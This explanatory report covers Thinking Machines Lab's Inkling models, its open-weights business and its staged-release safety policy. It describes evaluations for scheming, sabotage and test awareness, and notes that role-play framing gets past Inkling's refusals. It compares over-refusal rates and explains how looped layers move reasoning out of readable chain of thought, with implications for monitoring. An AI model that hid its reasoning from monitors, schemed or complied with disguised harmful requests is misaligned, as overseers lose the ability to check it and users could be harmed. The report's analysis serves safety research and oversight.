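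Inkling 2 Small makes fewer factual errors than its predecessor, Inkling-Small, mainly because it declines to answer more often. According to Artificial Analysis, accuracy rose only from 32% to 34%, while the hallucination rate fell from 61% to 27%. Wrong answers dropped from about 41 to about 18 per 100 questions.

It also reasons at greater length, writing about 150,000 tokens per task on the index, four times as many as Inkling-Small, and taking 28.5 minutes instead of 5.3. Low token prices keep the cost to $1.18 a task, against $7.77 for a Google model with the same score. That may suit a company running large jobs overnight much better than someone waiting for an answer.

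### How free models are meant to make money

Anyone can run Inkling without paying the lab, and other companies can charge for hosting it. Hugging Face, for instance, offers one-click deployment of Inkling-Small on its own hosting service (*Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*, 2026). The lab instead hopes to earn its money when customers adapt a model.

Inkling takes up nearly two terabytes of memory at two bytes per weight, a common format, before any training starts. Few organisations own suitable machines or know how to run them, so a company that likes the free model has good reason to fine-tune it on Tinker. Tinker also supports other developers' open-weight models, so the lab can earn from customers who prefer a stronger base model. Having its own models protects the lab if those developers stop releasing weights.

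The plan's weakness is that customers can take their fine-tuned weights elsewhere, and a competitor may offer the same training on the same free models. Tinker then has to compete on price, convenience and the lab's knowledge of its own models. The lab at first offered Inkling 2 Small only through Tinker. It said this was for safety testing, but the restriction also gave Tinker a brief head start.

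Little is known about how well this works. The September funding reports put annualised revenue, a recent period's sales scaled up to a year, at no less than a few hundred million dollars, but did not split it between training, running models and other contracts. If $300 million came entirely from training at $1.50 per million tokens, customers would have to train on 200 trillion tokens a year, more than four times what the lab used for Inkling's initial training. Much of the money more likely comes from more expensive models, charges for generating text or large individual contracts, but the lab has not published a breakdown.

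## What its leaders say and do about safety and openness

In its founding statement, Thinking Machines Lab promised to prevent misuse of its models while leaving users as much freedom as possible, and to share its methods for building safe systems with the rest of the industry. It also promised to help outside researchers who work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI to act on the goals and values people intend, by giving them code, datasets and model specs (written descriptions of how a model should behave).

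The two aims in the promise about misuse can conflict. A company that publishes a model's weights gives users about as much freedom as it can, but loses most of its power to stop them from doing harm. In July 2026, the lab released Inkling and published both an argument for letting people shape their own models and a policy for doing so safely.

### The case for decentralized alignment

Thinking Machines' *The Future Worth Building Is Human* is the lab's case for what it calls decentralized alignment, in which many differently trained AIs, shaped by their users, carry human values, rather than one model shaped by one company. The argument runs roughly as follows:

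1. Much useful knowledge is local, changes constantly and is hard to write down.
2. Values are also spread among individual people, and no company can collect them into one model.
3. If one company decides what values AI has, anyone who captures that company controls them.
4. People should therefore be able to train the weights themselves, because a prompt changes only the surface of a model's behaviour.

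The claim about knowledge comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that central planners fail because they cannot gather what millions of people know from their own work. The lab gives the examples of a chef developing a recipe and a shopkeeper changing prices. The lab accepts that AI can advance quickly on its own in chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and no relevant information is hidden.

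Hayek's point is a good reason to bring AI to the people who have the knowledge, but a weaker reason to retrain the model, since a shopkeeper can tell a general model what sold this week. Unwritten knowledge is also hard to use for fine-tuning, because someone first has to turn it into training data. Mantic's forecasting questions supplied that data, but most chefs have nothing similar. The argument works best for organisations that already record a lot of expert work, because a model can learn from examples of good judgment that nobody could state as rules.

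The lab objects that each big developer uses its current model to generate training data for the next one and to grade it. It argues that each generation then inherits the traits of the last, and every customer gets the same character. But the lab trained Inkling partly on the output of other open models. By the lab's own reasoning, Inkling probably picked up some of their traits, and a customer who fine-tunes it starts with those traits.

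People also share many values, and societies don't leave all of them to individual choice. It makes sense for users to decide a model's tone, priorities or taste, but much less for them to decide whether it should help with a murder. The lab seems to accept this in practice, since it trained Inkling to refuse harmful requests.

The worry about capture is more convincing. The lab draws on *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), in which Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments and companies look after people partly because they depend on people's work. If AI did most valuable work, that incentive would weaken, and who controlled the AI would matter a great deal. Open weights offer real protection, because someone who took over the lab could not recall the copies already downloaded, but they could still control the next model. Few organisations can afford to train a large model from scratch,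 so even a world of many fine-tuned AIs may depend on a handful of developers for the base models.

The lab offers no experiment to support the last step of its argument, that changing a model's weights does more than prompting it. Prompts plausibly leave a model's deeper habits in place, and the lab adds that a model whose core behaviour changed easily with prompts would be open to constant attack. But measurements are needed to show how much more fine-tuning achieves, and the lab has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells fine-tuning.

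People who can shape a model deeply can also shape it for harm. The lab raises this objection itself, quoting the mathematician John von Neumann's remark that nobody can separate the "lions from the lambs" in technology. It answers that safety takes continuous judgment and that it will research ways to make models safer "without taking away ownership", which is more an aim than an answer. The comparison with free markets is also weakest here. When a badly run shop loses its customers, the other shops carry on, but one model that helps someone make a biological weapon could do damage that thousands of safe models cannot undo.

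### Staged release

The lab gave a fuller answer in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published on 31 July 2026. The lab acknowledged that publishing weights is irreversible and that doing so indiscriminately would be unsafe. Its main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities. Such a model could help defenders repair their systems, but attackers could also use it against systems that had not yet been repaired.

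The lab proposed a staged release, which widens access to a model step by step as evidence about risk allows. A developer might take these steps:

- Let selected defenders use the model early, so that they can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have it.
- Let vetted defenders fine-tune it to build tools that detect or block attacks.
- Give vetted safety researchers access to its internal workings.
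- Let the public use it on the developer's computers, where the developer can watch for misuse.
- Publish the weights.

The order is not fixed, and a model need not reach the last step. At each point the developer should choose "the most open option the evidence supports". Hosted fine-tuning, as on Tinker, comes between ordinary use and open weights. It allows more misuse than a chatbot because customers can train the model's behaviour, but the company can monitor them and cut them off. The lab benefits from this argument because one of its safety measures is also its main product, but the reasoning holds up regardless.

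The lab also hopes to make the models themselves less dangerous by removing hazardous material from their training data. Further training can easily remove a model's refusals, but this doesn't expose knowledge the model never learned. The lab cites early experiments in which filtering out documents about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons lowered scores on dangerous tasks and left unrelated abilities intact. It warns that a capable model might work out the missing knowledge for itself. Filtering seems less promising for hacking, the risk the lab uses to explain why it needs a policy, because hacking overlaps with ordinary programming. It seems more promising for biology, which depends heavily on specific experimental findings.

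The lab admits that its policy leaves the hardest questions open: what evidence should justify the next stage, how to treat uncertainty, what change in a model should halt the process, and how to measure whether society is ready. So far, the lab itself judges whether the evidence supports moving to the next stage. The policy names no test result that would block a release and gives no outsider the power to block one. The lab promised a more detailed framework with stop conditions, but in November it was still referring readers to the July post.

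### How the lab tested Inkling

The lab released Inkling without taking it through these stages in public. It published the weights on 15 July, the day it announced the model and sixteen days before the policy. It held back Inkling-Small for further testing and released that model's weights on 30 July, according to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026).

The lab tested both models before releasing them. Its own staff checked what the models knew about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether the models could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. They also tested the models with direct requests for harmful content and with tasks that involved using tools. Another set of tests paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and across text, images and audio.

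Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling:

| Tester | What it looked for |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse, measured against the lab's model spec |
| Handshake AI | Harm to vulnerable users, including self-harm, eating disorders and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks |
| Apollo Research | Loss of control, including scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested |

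The lab found that the models would not pose new risks if someone removed their safeguards, and that they remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk "beyond what existing open-weight models already pose", not that Inkling was safe in absolute terms. The outside testers made the same comparison, according to the lab's summary of their results. This is a sensible standard for a single release, because withholding a model does little good if criminals can download an equally capable one. But if every developer uses it, each can release a model slightly more dangerous than the last and so raise the baseline for the next. The lab calls the comparison "important but not sufficient" and expects to change its approach as its models near the frontier. It has not yet had to show what it would do with a model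 that failed the comparison.

There is better evidence on the promise to combine safety with freedom. Thinking Machines' model card for Inkling includes results on FORTRESS, which tests whether a model resists harmful requests and still answers harmless ones. Inkling scored 78% on the harmful requests, the best of the six open-weight models listed, and about 96% on the harmless ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 96% on the harmful requests but 55% on the harmless ones. Inkling is therefore less protective than Claude Fable 5 but much less likely to refuse a harmless request.

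Those scores describe the model as the lab released it. The lab admits that anyone with the weights can remove the refusals, and that Inkling sometimes complies when a user presents a harmful request as role-play or asks indirectly. It advises companies that build on Inkling to add their own filters. This is good advice, but it leaves Inkling's safety in everyday use largely up to businesses the lab doesn't control.

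The lab has been less open about how it made the model. Willison found the model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American labs. The separate document on training data was even shorter, and he found "almost nothing of interest in it". The card lists the sources only as public material, third-party data and synthetic data. This weakens the lab's claim that open weights make training choices "inspectable", because researchers can study how Inkling behaves and alter it, but they can't tell from the weights alone what the lab included or left out.

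### Inkling 2 Small as a test of the policy

Inkling 2 Small was the first model the lab released after publishing its policy. On 5 November 2026 Thinking Machines Lab offered it on Tinker with closed weights and said it was following the July approach. Customers could fine-tune the model but could not download the results until the lab released the weights, since a download would have effectively given them the weights early. The lab intended to publish the weights "next week", after outside testers finished.

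The weights were probably public by early December, when EconoTimes listed the model among American open-weight models. The exact release date is uncertain, as is whether the lab met its target of the week beginning 9 November.

The lab held back the weights while testing continued, as it had said it would. But it announced their likely release date before the tests were complete, so it evidently expected to pass. A week is also very little time to learn from public use, which the July policy gives as a main reason for the monitored stage, and it is hardly enough for defenders to build anything. This was not necessarily reckless, because stronger Chinese models were already available to download. The policy has so far delayed a release only slightly, and the lab has not yet had to make a difficult decision under it.

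### Inkling 2 Mini and unwritten reasoning

The lab announced its next model, Inkling 2 Mini, on 20 November and published the weights the same day. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes a model with 26.4 billion weights that runs on a laptop. The model is much weaker than Inkling 2 Small, so the usual worries about misuse are smaller, but its design raises a different problem.

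A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, normally once per layer. Inkling 2 Mini has 24 layers and runs 12 of them three times, so each token goes through 48 layer passes. This lets the model reason more before it writes each token, but nobody can read the extra reasoning.

Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and people can check it for signs of deception or other bad behaviour. In 2025 John Schulman, the lab's chief scientist, joined Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever in endorsing a call for developers to consider how their decisions affect this kind of monitoring. A year later the lab released a model that does more of its reasoning where people can't read it.

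To measure the effect, the lab used a research variant that can repeat its layers a varying number of times, and estimated how long a task it could do without writing down any reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Researchers find out how long people need for each question, with a calculator, pencil and paper, and then find the human time at which the model succeeds on half the questions. The variant's estimated time rose from 16 seconds with one pass through the repeated layers to 37 seconds with three. On a test of step-by-step reasoning, it kept improving up to ten passes, twice as many as it had trained with.

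The lab's other monitoring results were more reassuring. The written reasoning became shorter with more passes but stayed readable, and the model did not score higher on tests of sabotage. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) also reports that the model still writes a great deal, about 152,000 tokens per task, or 38% more than a Qwen model with the same overall score.

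Shorter reasoning may still make models harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that models were easier to monitor when they reasoned at greater length, and that watching only their actions and answers worked far worse than reading their reasoning. The sabotage result is also weak evidence about larger models, because a small one may not be capable of much sabotage. Tasks that take a person 37 seconds leave little room for an elaborate hidden plan. The larger concern is what would happen if a company more than doubled a frontier model's unwritten reasoning in the same way.

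No outside criticism of Inkling 2 Mini itself seems to have appeared in its first two weeks, though the general concern is older. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* warns that some design changes could make monitoring much harder, and proposes that companies disclose how far their models can reason without writing their reasoning down. Thinking Machines did much of this by explaining the design, publishing measurements and releasing the research variant so that others could repeat them. This is probably the clearest case so far of the lab keeping its promise to help outside alignment researchers.

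### Murati on people and power

Murati discussed these questions with Bloomberg's Emily Chang on 4 June 2026. *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026) called this her first major public appearance in 18 months. She accepted that AI that works mostly alone is "quite a fast way" to make progress, but thought researchers had neglected human intent and the messiness of real work. She compared people and AI to two riders on a tandem bicycle, with the stronger one pedalling harder uphill (CEOInterviews, *Mira Murati on human-AI collaboration*).

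The comparison does not address what happens when one rider no longer needs the other. Chang asked whether people would eventually not need to be involved. Murati, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Mira Murati on AI safety*, favoured keeping humans in the loop "for as long as we can". Her wording is more guarded than the lab's July essay, which treats human participation as a lasting source of better AI, and suggests she thinks close collaboration could end.

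Murati's comments on governance are harder to reconcile with her own position, since under the terms reported in 2025 she can outvote all her fellow directors combined. According to the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Thinking Machines’ Murati on AI’s Next Chapter* (2026), Chang asked whether the public should trust the industry's current leaders, including Sam Altman. Murati replied that governance "should not hinge on one person" and that there should be checks and balances, because even well-intentioned people misjudge the consequences of their decisions.

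She may have wanted such terms partly to prevent her board from removing her, as OpenAI's board removed Altman in 2023. She told Chang that his removal could have destroyed the company, and that OpenAI would quite likely have "imploded" if she had not acted. But the faults she identified were the lack of a transition plan and too little transparency, and a board can correct both without giving one director the deciding vote.

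Murati also wants people to have the knowledge and tools to judge a model's safety for themselves, rather than have an authority certify it, and gave this as part of the reason for her lab's more open approach. This could work well for many decisions, since a customer who dislikes Inkling's behaviour can retrain it or choose another model. It works badly for the decision to publish a dangerous model's weights, which nobody can reverse and which affects people who never chose to use the model. Outside testers can advise the lab on that decision, but if the reported terms still apply, Murati has the final say.
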